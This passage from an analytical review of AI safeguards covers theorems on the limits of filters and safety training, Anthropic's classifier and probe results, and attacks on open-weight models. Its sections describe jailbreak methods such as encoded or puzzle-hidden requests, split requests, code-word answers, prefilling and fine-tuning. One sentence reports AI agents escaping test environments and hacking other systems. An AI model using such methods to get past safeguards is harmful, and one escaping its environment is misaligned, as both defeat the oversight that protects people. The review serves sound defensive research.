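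These results do little to test the theorems. The prompts contained no puzzles, so the filters had enough computation to process them but misclassified them. Both filters are small and date from 2024, and neither represents the classifiers that leading companies now run in production. In a second test that came closer to the theory, the researchers encoded the prompts in simple ways that a capable model can undo. The share that passed Llama Guard 2 rose to between 66% and 88%, depending on the encoding. Unlike the prompts in the proof, however, encoded text looks unusual enough for a filter to block it without decoding it.

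In October 2025, Jaiden Fairoze and others used the same idea against commercial chatbots, including Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and xAI's Grok. The chatbots decoded the hidden requests and answered them. Quanta Magazine attributes this to filters too weak to decode the requests, while Ball and colleagues describe the attack as defeating safeguards inside the models. Under either explanation, the models' own safety training failed, because they complied after decoding the requests. This counts against the second part of the built-in claim, that safeguards inside the model can succeed where filters fail.

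### The gap between model and filter

To exploit the gap, an attacker needs a puzzle that takes more steps than the filter can run but no more than the model can. If the filter can run 1,000 steps, the range of usable difficulties is narrow when the model can run 1,500 and very wide when it can run a million. The argument therefore gets stronger as models get more computation while their filters stay small. Ball and colleagues note that the largest version of Llama Guard has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than models such as GPT-5. Longer reasoning may widen the gap more than extra parameters do, because a time-lock puzzle requires steps in sequence, and much of the work that extra parameters add can run in parallel.

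From this they conclude that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability. Wei and colleagues' similar idea of safety-capability parity concerned how sophisticated a safeguard is, not how much computation it uses. The theorems don't quite support the conclusion. They show that a much weaker filter can fail, but not that a filter needs equal resources or that equal resources would be enough. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the main theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, though attackers might still find inputs that fool it.

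Ball and colleagues also draw the philosophical conclusion that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They picture a powerful model as a brain in a vat, with filters controlling what goes in and out, and argue that this arrangement can't make the system safe. (They apply the same reasoning to Scientist AI, a proposal to have a model without goals of its own check the work of other models.) A filter as capable as the model, they argue, would make the untrusted model unnecessary, and the filter itself would have to be made safe.

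This last step is open to question. A filter as large as the model could still be a specialist that judges answers but can't write them, so it wouldn't replace the model. It may also be easier to train for safety, because it doesn't have to balance safety against helpfulness. In the proofs, separating intelligence from judgment fails because the judge has too little computation or information, and a developer could supply more of either.

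To answer a hidden request, a model first has to decode it, so its activations or written reasoning should contain traces of the decoded request. An activation probe could look for these traces in the activations without solving any puzzle. Khatri and colleagues make the related argument that separate guard models are the best option for someone who has only black-box access, but don't use the information inside the model. The theorems assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals, so they don't apply to probes, though this doesn't prove that probes work.

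### Limits on perfect checking

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always work out whether a text breaks it. The proof assumes that the model can produce any finite text, and it puts no limit on how much computation the filter uses. For example, a filter can perfectly enforce a ban on a list of phrases, but not a ban on code that would ever delete a file, because no program can predict what every other program will do when it runs.

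If a policy is undecidable, every filter, however capable, makes infinitely many mistakes. Those mistakes can still be rare, since even a filter that got one text in every trillion wrong would make infinitely many. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error and does not show that guardrails are ineffective. The result from Ball and colleagues covers a different failure, since a policy can be decidable and still take more computation to check than a filter has.

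More encouragingly, they also prove that software can enforce some rules perfectly if it sees each of a program's actions just before it happens and can stop it. Such a monitor doesn't have to predict anything. It works for any rule where some program can decide whether the actions so far break it. For example, a monitor can stop every payment to an account that isn't on an approved list, whatever text led an agent to attempt it. This supports David C's advice to restrict an agent's actions with conventional software. It also counts against the strongest version of the claim that safety must be built in, because the guarantee comes entirely from outside the model. But the guarantee covers only the rule as written, and a payment to an approved account can still be a mistake.

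In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the broader argument that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The argument extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a 1931 result in logic. Vassilev counts safety training and the cleaning of training data as guardrails, so the argument, if correct, gives no reason to prefer built-in safeguards to filters.

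The proof doesn't seem to establish this, though. It shows that the guardrails can't verify a certain true statement about the length of the shortest program that could produce a given forbidden prompt. But a filter can block the prompt without verifying that statement. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would be useless, but no forbidden prompt would get past it. The practical advice in NIST's June 2026 announcement is sensible with or without the proof. It recommends constantly searching for new attacks, making regular updates and planning for quick recovery, so that attacks require more resources than attackers have.

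### Limits on safety training

Safety training faces mathematical limits as well. The best-known come from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They proved that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can bring it back. They treat a model's output as a mixture of two components:

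$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha)P_{+}$$

Here $P_{-}$ is the badly behaved component, $P_{+}$ is the well-behaved component, and $\alpha$ is the weight of $P_{-}$ before any prompt. Safety training lowers $\alpha$.

A prompt shifts these weights, because the model continues text in the manner of what it has already read. Suppose an attacker fills the prompt with sentences typical of $P_{-}$. Each is more likely to come from $P_{-}$ than from $P_{+}$, typically by a factor of at least $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how easy it is to tell the components apart. After $n$ sentences, the odds in favour of the bad component are roughly

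$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n}$$

If $\alpha$ is one in a million and $\beta$ is 5, the bad component has a weight of about 2% after two sentences, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. Making it a thousand times rarer to begin with would cost the attacker only one or two more sentences. The theorem itself gives a prompt length that is always enough:

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}+\log 4\right)$$

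where $\delta$ is how close the model's average behaviour has to come to that of the bad component.

Wolf and colleagues extend this to other safeguards. If the developer adds standing instructions to behave well, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for $P_{+}$, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. If the system generates $k$ answers and shows the best one, the attacker needs about $(\log k)/\beta$ more sentences. With 16 answers, the number used in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study, and a $\beta$ of 5, the attacker needs about half a sentence more. This last result assumes that the system always shows one of its answers, so it doesn't cover a filter that can reject all 16.

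To test the theory, the researchers used Meta's Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. They couldn't extract a real bad component, so they trained a copy of the model to express disagreeable attitudes and used sentences from the copy as the prompt. The original model began to take on the same attitudes after about three sentences, close to the number they had estimated from the theory. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that $\beta$ was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the base model. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. The test measured attitudes, so it is weaker evidence about whether a model will give out dangerous instructions.

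The assumptions are fairly strong. The bad component has to stay bad whatever the prompt, each new sentence has to keep adding evidence for it, and the attacker needs room for a long enough prompt. Anil and colleagues' attacks with long prompts are broadly consistent with the theory, but the power-law growth they found is much slower than the formula's exponential growth, and the attacks needed many more examples. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of their result still holds if the evidence from each new sentence shrinks as the prompt grows.

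The theorem also leaves out several safeguards. It doesn't apply if $\alpha$ is zero, so it doesn't rule out removing dangerous material before pretraining, provided the model never learns that material. It also doesn't cover methods that steer a model's internal signals while it runs, or filters that reject the attacker's prompt.

The formula doesn't include model size, so the theory doesn't settle whether larger models are harder to misuse. That depends on how size affects $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If larger models learn more from the same safety training, $\alpha$ falls and the attacker has to write a little more. If they are also better at telling one kind of text from another, $\beta$ rises and the attacker can write less.

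Ordinary safety training does seem likely to leave $\alpha$ above zero. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse the common approach of rewarding good answers while penalising any drift from the base model. The best possible result of such training gives each answer $y$ the probability

$$P_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto P_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

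where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If a harmful answer's reward is 10 points lower than a safe one's and $\lambda$ is 1, training makes the harmful answer about 22,000 times less likely relative to the safe one, but never impossible. A smaller $\lambda$ suppresses it further. It also magnifies any errors in the reward, and the researchers prove that the resulting loss can grow exponentially as $\lambda$ shrinks.

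In the experiments, generating several answers and keeping the best came close to the theoretical limit, while three common training methods fell well short. This fits the results for rejection sampling in Anthropic's 2022 study. But generating the extra answers takes more computation every time the model runs.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that training that only shifts the probabilities of a model's answers leaves harmful ones possible, and that a filter with limited computation may miss some of them. When they gave filters around several recent models more computation, the rate of harmful answers fell but levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. This is weak evidence of a mathematical limit, because they used keywords to decide which answers were harmful, and their filters relied largely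 on keywords and similar surface features. Even a proof that the rate can't reach zero wouldn't show whether it is one in ten or one in ten million, which has to be measured for each safeguard.

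## Tests of filters and monitors placed around a model

People who build filters and monitors argue that safeguards outside the model give operators kinds of control that training can't provide, though they rarely promise an error rate of zero. The best test of the limits of that control is the thousands of hours outsiders have spent attacking Anthropic's filters.

### The case for safeguards outside the model

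Kim and colleagues argue for outside safeguards on robots that run on large AI models. They say engineers can check and update these safeguards without retraining the model, and can combine several, each aimed at a different danger. The model also can't bypass a safeguard that every command must pass through on its way to the motors. Training is a poor substitute partly because real-world data rarely include catastrophes, the failures that matter most.

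The design has two gates. A decision gate checks the robot's plan before the robot acts, and an action gate checks each command to the motors. In a hypothetical example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A monitor marks out a zone around the child, with a radius of 1 metre for a hot object and 0.3 metres if the only risk is a collision. The action gate then slows the robot and steers it round the zone, whereas a simple rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan still in its grip. The action gate needs no information about what a child is or why heat is dangerous, so it still works if the planning model's interpretation of the situation is wrong.

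Kim and colleagues concede that a guard may be an AI model trained on much the same data as the model it checks, so both may miss the same hazard. They therefore want the guard to share as little as possible with the model, and to judge the model's plans and commands without relying on its internal signals. A large guard may also be too slow for a moving robot.

Some harms build up over a conversation. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe an "observer" model that checks each reply another model proposes and can block it, redirect it or have it rewritten. They used it in systems for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools, and could change its rules without retraining the underlying model. They do not claim an absolute guarantee, partly because social norms such as "do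 not escalate conflict" are hard to turn into tests a program can apply.

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, place guardrails furthest from the model, on each use of AI. They built DBOT, a system that values companies in the style of their New York University colleague Aswath Damodaran. Unlike Damodaran, DBOT gives varying answers even when nothing has changed. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7% of their average, and they could not remove the variation. They conclude that hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible, and that lawmakers and companies should decide what each use requires, such as age checks for an AI companion or disclosure of the expected variation for a financial tool.

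This is thin evidence about misuse, because DBOT is a single system and random variation is a different problem from a deliberate attack. But the acceptable error for a misuse filter also depends on what the filter is for. A filter that misses one attack in a hundred may be good enough for insults but far too weak for biological weapons.

Limits on what a system can do may also fail. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems.

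### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic aimed its filters at one danger, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and mainly at universal jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company builds them:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden.
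2. A model without safety training writes requests and answers of both kinds.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds known types of jailbreak. A model also generates new attacks.
4. Developers fine-tune language models on the results, together with a large set of harmless conversations, to turn them into classifiers.

One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. To cover a new danger, the company changes the constitution and repeats the process, without changing the guarded model.

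Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering rewards of up to $15,000, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find a single jailbreak that would get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

The prototype that people spent 3,000 hours attacking was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, which was not part of that test, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws,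 found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the human testers. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the prompt classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure of 16% is low because many testers had reworded the questions so far that the answers were no longer harmful. In this test, the classifiers reduced successful attacks far more than safety training did, the reverse of what the claim that safety must be built in predicts. The comparison favored the classifiers, though, because developers had trained them for this one danger and had trained the model to behave well in general.

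In another experiment, they trained classifiers of five sizes from one model family, with the same settings and amount of data. At a fixed rate of false alarms, larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks. For prompt classifiers, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks also shrank with size. This is controlled evidence that larger classifiers work better, but it doesn't show whether the models they protect become harder to misuse as those models grow.

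### The successor of January 2026

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer in code words. A classifier that sees only the answer can't tell what the code words stand for. These tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to GPQA's science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

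Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. An answer about food flavourings looks harmless unless it is read with a question that asked the model to use "food flavourings" to mean something else. The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious flaws, but it used 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model had to read every answer.

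To save computation, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front. It reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the stronger one. Since a false alarm at this stage leads only to a second look, the cheap classifier can afford to be jumpy. It costs about a third as much to run as the stronger classifier. If checking all traffic with the stronger one costs 1, the cascade costs about

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

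and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Together with newer classifiers and other engineering improvements, this reduced the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

Most of the remaining computation was in the first stage, so the researchers replaced that stage with an activation probe, which reuses numbers the guarded model has already computed. For a model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe reading every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

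A simple probe gives too many false alarms, because one odd word can push its score up. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the probe's raw score $z$ over 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Another difficulty is that each training label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score an exchange still in progress. Two conversations can open with the same harmless sentences, and only one may turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward an intermediate score for the shared opening. The researchers instead weighted each position's error in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, so an error at a position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one at a position that scores −3. Training then penalizes the probe very little for scoring the opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

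In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Testers attacked each design. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

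| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Computation, relative to old system | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
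| Final: probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

### How firm the improvement is

The reduction in computation is the best-supported result, though its size depends on the comparison. The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the old system. Anthropic estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% more computation.

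Most of the fall in refusals came before the change of design. Anthropic compares the new design's rate of 0.05% with the 2025 version's 0.38%, but the old design, as rebuilt for the new tests, refused only 0.073%.

Robustness is the hardest to judge, because so few attacks succeeded. The final system had one successful attack in 198,000 queries, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand, above the rate measured for the old system. The three newer designs together had 8 successes in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. If each query is independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the new designs' favour about one time in twenty. The new approach is probably more robust, but the ranking of the three newer designs has little evidence behind it. The questions, rewards and guarded models also changed between tests.

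The bounty results also depended on who was attacking. No tester in the programme found a jailbreak that made the two-stage cascade, an intermediate system without probes, answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's bounty record doesn't rule out that such experts could break it too, and the UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

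### Small guards and large models

Apart from the prototype, these filters ran on models smaller than the one they protected. Classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the two-stage cascade, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and another about a third of its size guarded Claude Opus 4. These small filters did well, although Ball and colleagues proved that a filter with far less computation than a model can't stop every attack on some specially constructed model.

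Real attackers face constraints that the proof assumes away. The model in the proof unpacks hidden requests without loss, whereas Opus 4 got many more answers wrong when it had to work through disguises. The old design's worst failure occurred because the answer classifier wasn't given the question, which had little to do with computing power.

The theorem holds, but it poorly predicts how often a small filter fails against today's attackers. That could change. The size difference between Haiku and Opus may be small compared with the gap the theorem requires, and the testers weren't trying to build cryptographic puzzles. A future model that could follow elaborately disguised requests without losing accuracy would remove one of the filter's main advantages. Sharma and colleagues' finding that larger classifiers catch more also suggests that developers can't keep the filter small indefinitely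 as the model grows.

### Reading the model's internal signals

Anthropic's most robust system was partly internal, because its probe reads activations inside Claude. The system left the model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't support the claim that developers must train or design safety into the model. But it does count against checking only the model's inputs and outputs.

The probe was useful partly because it made different mistakes. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from human testers, its scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier let through fewer attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less computation. The probe reads the model's internal signals, yet it was the more independent check in this test. This complicates Kim and colleagues' advice to keep a guard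 away from those signals for fear that it would share the model's blind spots.

Khatri and colleagues tested how well a probe can detect harmful prompts on its own. They trained a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters to label prompts harmful or harmless from the final layer's activations at the last token of each prompt in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, and is 100% for a perfect detector. The probe scored 83.5% on a test set called AEGIS 2.0, compared with 77.3% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter more than 600 times its size. On another test set, the probe scored 82.7%, compared with 89.9% for the best separate filter.

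Its most striking score, 99.1% on the WildJailbreak set, is weak evidence about jailbreaks because the researchers used only the plainly worded prompts and left out the adversarial ones. They leave robustness to attack for future work. They argue that an attacker who sees only text can't easily counter a detector that reads internal signals. But the attacker's text produces those signals, and someone who can see which prompts get blocked can keep rewording them.

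*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that even ordinary typos can break activation probes. A typo sharply changes the activations at the affected word, but the effect fades quickly over the text that follows. Probes that read only one position, such as the last token, are probably the most vulnerable.

Long prompts caused a worse failure at Google DeepMind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe averaged its score over the whole prompt, and it missed 99% of harmful requests buried in very long prompts made up mostly of computer code. A short request barely changes the average in such a prompt. For example, if 500 harmful tokens score 4 and 899,500 harmless ones score −1, the average is about −1. A better design averages the scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3%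 of the requests, although the researchers had trained it only on short prompts.

The improved probe design helped less when harmful requests were disguised. When a model rewrote each request as part of a story, the probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model used to filter the same text, missed 21%. The probe did better on known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% compared with Gemini's 8.7%. Combining the two, with only the uncertain 8% of cases sent to Gemini, gave a lower overall error than either alone at about a fiftieth of Gemini's cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google has put such probes into its products, but the researchers say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

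These miss rates are worse than Anthropic's, partly because of the subject. Requests to attack a computer system closely resemble requests to defend one, and both resemble everyday programming. The researchers also set their threshold to avoid false alarms on ordinary traffic, counting each false alarm as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A company more worried about misses could choose a different threshold for the same probe.

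More training data may narrow the gap. Reflection AI trained a probe for its Beam model on about a million labelled passages, most from long sessions in which an agent uses software tools. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* reports that the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the same text. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. Kimi had no special training for the task, so the comparison favours the probe. On short, isolated requests, Kimi and two other language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

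The researchers then replayed successful attacks that an automated attacker had made on Beam. With the probe, the estimated attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But a persistent attacker needs only one success. Before monitoring, the attacker had succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 harmful tasks, and the probe missed at least one success on 16 of the 88. The attacker had also worked without any feedback from the probe, so an attacker who knew it was there might do better.

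### Filters on products in 2026

By mid-2026, companies were relying on such filters to release models they considered too dangerous to release without them. Claude Fable 5 belongs to the same class as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as developing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. When Fable 5's classifiers detect cybersecurity work, Opus 4.8 answers in its place. Anthropic reported in the June 2026 system card, its account of the model's abilities and safety tests, that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The filter removed most of the newer model's advantage without any retraining.

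Those tests show that the classifiers recognise cybersecurity work when it is not disguised. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, but Anthropic disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. When Anthropic restored access to the model after the US government's restrictions, it published a list of what the classifiers should and should not block, along with a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

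For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This does not rule out less severe ones, and Anthropic helped write the severity scale. The company also said that the model's greater skill called for a wider margin of safety, so the classifiers would still block some harmless or borderline work, though with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, then put more effort into training the next model, GPT-6 Astra, to refuse. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When it uses Astra internally, OpenAI also isolates the model more strictly and monitors everything it does as an agent, including its written reasoning. These measures guard against harmful actions that no user asked for, which a filter on users' requests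 would miss.

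## Tests of safeguards trained into the weights

Anthropic can put filters around Claude because it runs the model on computers it controls. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters, write the start of the model's answer, alter its internal signals or train it further, and the developer cannot see this or recall the copies. The only safeguards left are those in the weights, which the attacker can also change. Open-weight models are therefore the hardest test of the claim that safety must be built in.

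No safeguard in the weights can be permanent under these conditions, since an attacker with enough money and data could train a new model. A safeguard's practical value depends on how much work it takes to get round, and most methods have taken very little. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training consistently undid earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples.

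### Refusals a few words deep

Ordinary safety training is easy to undo partly because it changes so little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) used 330 harmful requests to compare the base and safety-trained versions of two models with about 7 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

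The base models had no such habit and gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma). When the researchers made them start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had learned in pretraining that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore look successful even if it only makes a model likely to open with a refusal.

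To see whether this was what had happened, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and measured, at each position $t$, how far safety training had moved the model's predictions for the next token:

$$D_t = \sum_w P_{\text{safe}}(w)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{safe}}(w)}{P_{\text{base}}(w)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $w$, and both probabilities are conditioned on the request and the answer so far. $D_t$ is zero where the two versions assign the same probabilities to the next token. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

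The danger is easiest to see by splitting the probability of a harmful answer into two factors:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{harmful opening}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{harmful opening})$$

Suppose safety training cuts the first factor from 0.7 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The model now gives the harmful answer less than once in a thousand tries. An attacker who supplies the opening sets the first factor to 1, and the probability rises to 0.9.

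In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening tokens of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Against the safety-trained Llama, this succeeded 42.1% of the time with five tokens and 57.0% with 40. Fine-tuning attacks exploit the same weakness. When Qi and colleagues trained the model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

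Ordinary training rarely covers what a model should do once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't write half of a harmful one and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would come after one.

Qi and colleagues therefore created the missing examples from 256 harmful requests with harmful answers. In half of the training cases, they cut the answer off at a random point within its first 100 tokens and put a refusal there. They trained Llama 2 on these examples together with ordinary instructions, which they paired with the model's own earlier answers to keep it helpful. Prefilling attacks then succeeded between 2.8% and 4.5% of the time. The model's win rate on a standard comparison of answer quality fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

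The prefilling result is the least surprising, because the new examples closely resemble that attack. It is more informative that the training also helped against attacks it didn't include. The success rate of GCG, an automated search for attack strings, fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same requests. The success rate of an attack that samples answers under unusual settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. GCG normally searches for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely, so an attacker who knew about the deeper training might do better by targeting text further into the answer.

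Later work has continued in this direction. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe answers about three times as much as a standard method, and that most of this advantage persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens. It also reports better resistance to prefilling. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. The difference is much clearer if researchers insert, partway through the answer, the marker that normally opens the model's turn. So a model's activations can contain usable information about harm late in an answer even if the model hasn't been trained to stop there.

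The Llama model retrained for deeper refusals lost less of its safety when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data still made it unsafe. A different fine-tuning procedure, which strongly penalises changes to the first five tokens, worked better. With it, training on the 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the normal procedure.

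This could help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, since the company chooses the procedure, but it doesn't protect open weights, because an attacker will use the normal procedure.

### Circuit breakers

Another approach is to train on the model's internal states instead of its words. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that attackers can phrase a request in endless ways, but the model has to pass through similar internal states to write the harmful answer. Training that makes those states unusable should therefore prevent the answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

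They kept the original model fixed as a reference and trained a copy with a small set of added weights. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run both models on harmful text and compare their activations. Penalise the copy if its activations point in the same direction as the original's.
2. Run both on harmless text, and penalise the copy if its activations differ from the original's.
3. Adjust the added weights to reduce the two penalties together.

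With $h$ for the original's activations and $h'$ for the copy's, the quantity to reduce is

$$c_1 \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}\right)_{\text{harmful}} + \; c_2\,\lVert h - h'\rVert_{\text{harmless}}$$

The fraction is 1 when the activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training aims for right angles, so that the copy's state shares as little as possible with the state that produced the harmful text. At the start $c_1$ has all the weight, and by the end the two coefficients are equal. When the finished model begins a harmful answer, its processing is disrupted and the answer breaks down.

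Circuit breakers change the model's weights, unlike an activation probe, so they count as a built-in safeguard. They also need no separate program to check the text.

Averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, the attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model with 7 billion. For Mistral, Zou and colleagues also compared the method with a version adversarially trained against GCG.

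| Attack on Mistral | Refusal training | Adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Direct changes to the input's numerical form | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |

Adversarial training did slightly better than circuit breakers on the attack it was trained against and much worse on the others shown here, even though circuit breakers were not trained against any of them. Its weaker results on the other attacks fit what Howe and colleagues found with classifiers, where protection often failed to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Circuit breakers still let through nearly a quarter of the rewritten requests, which anyone can send through a chat window.

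Circuit breakers did worse in later tests. The last row of the table describes an attacker who directly adjusts the numbers that represent words inside the model, rather than the words themselves. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports that a few simple changes to that attack raised its success rate to 100%. Zou and colleagues had called this kind of access unrealistically strong, and for a commercial chatbot it is, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model has it. The result also weakens the original reasoning, since some inputs evidently lead to harmful answers despite the redirected states.

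O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the dangerous topic quickly removed the protection that circuit breakers had given their models. A company adapting such a model to its own work could remove the safeguard without meaning to. The researchers think this happens because circuit-breaker training, like refusal training, leaves the knowledge from pretraining in place. If they are right, a lasting safeguard has to start with what the model learns during pretraining.

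### Rewriting the pretraining data

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. A language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explanations of the harm. For instance, it turned a bare caption about a lynching into a parent's conversation with a child. The researchers used the most harmful text to create dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and essays on why the behaviour is wrong. In the last version, they also inserted a special warning tag at various points in harmful passages.

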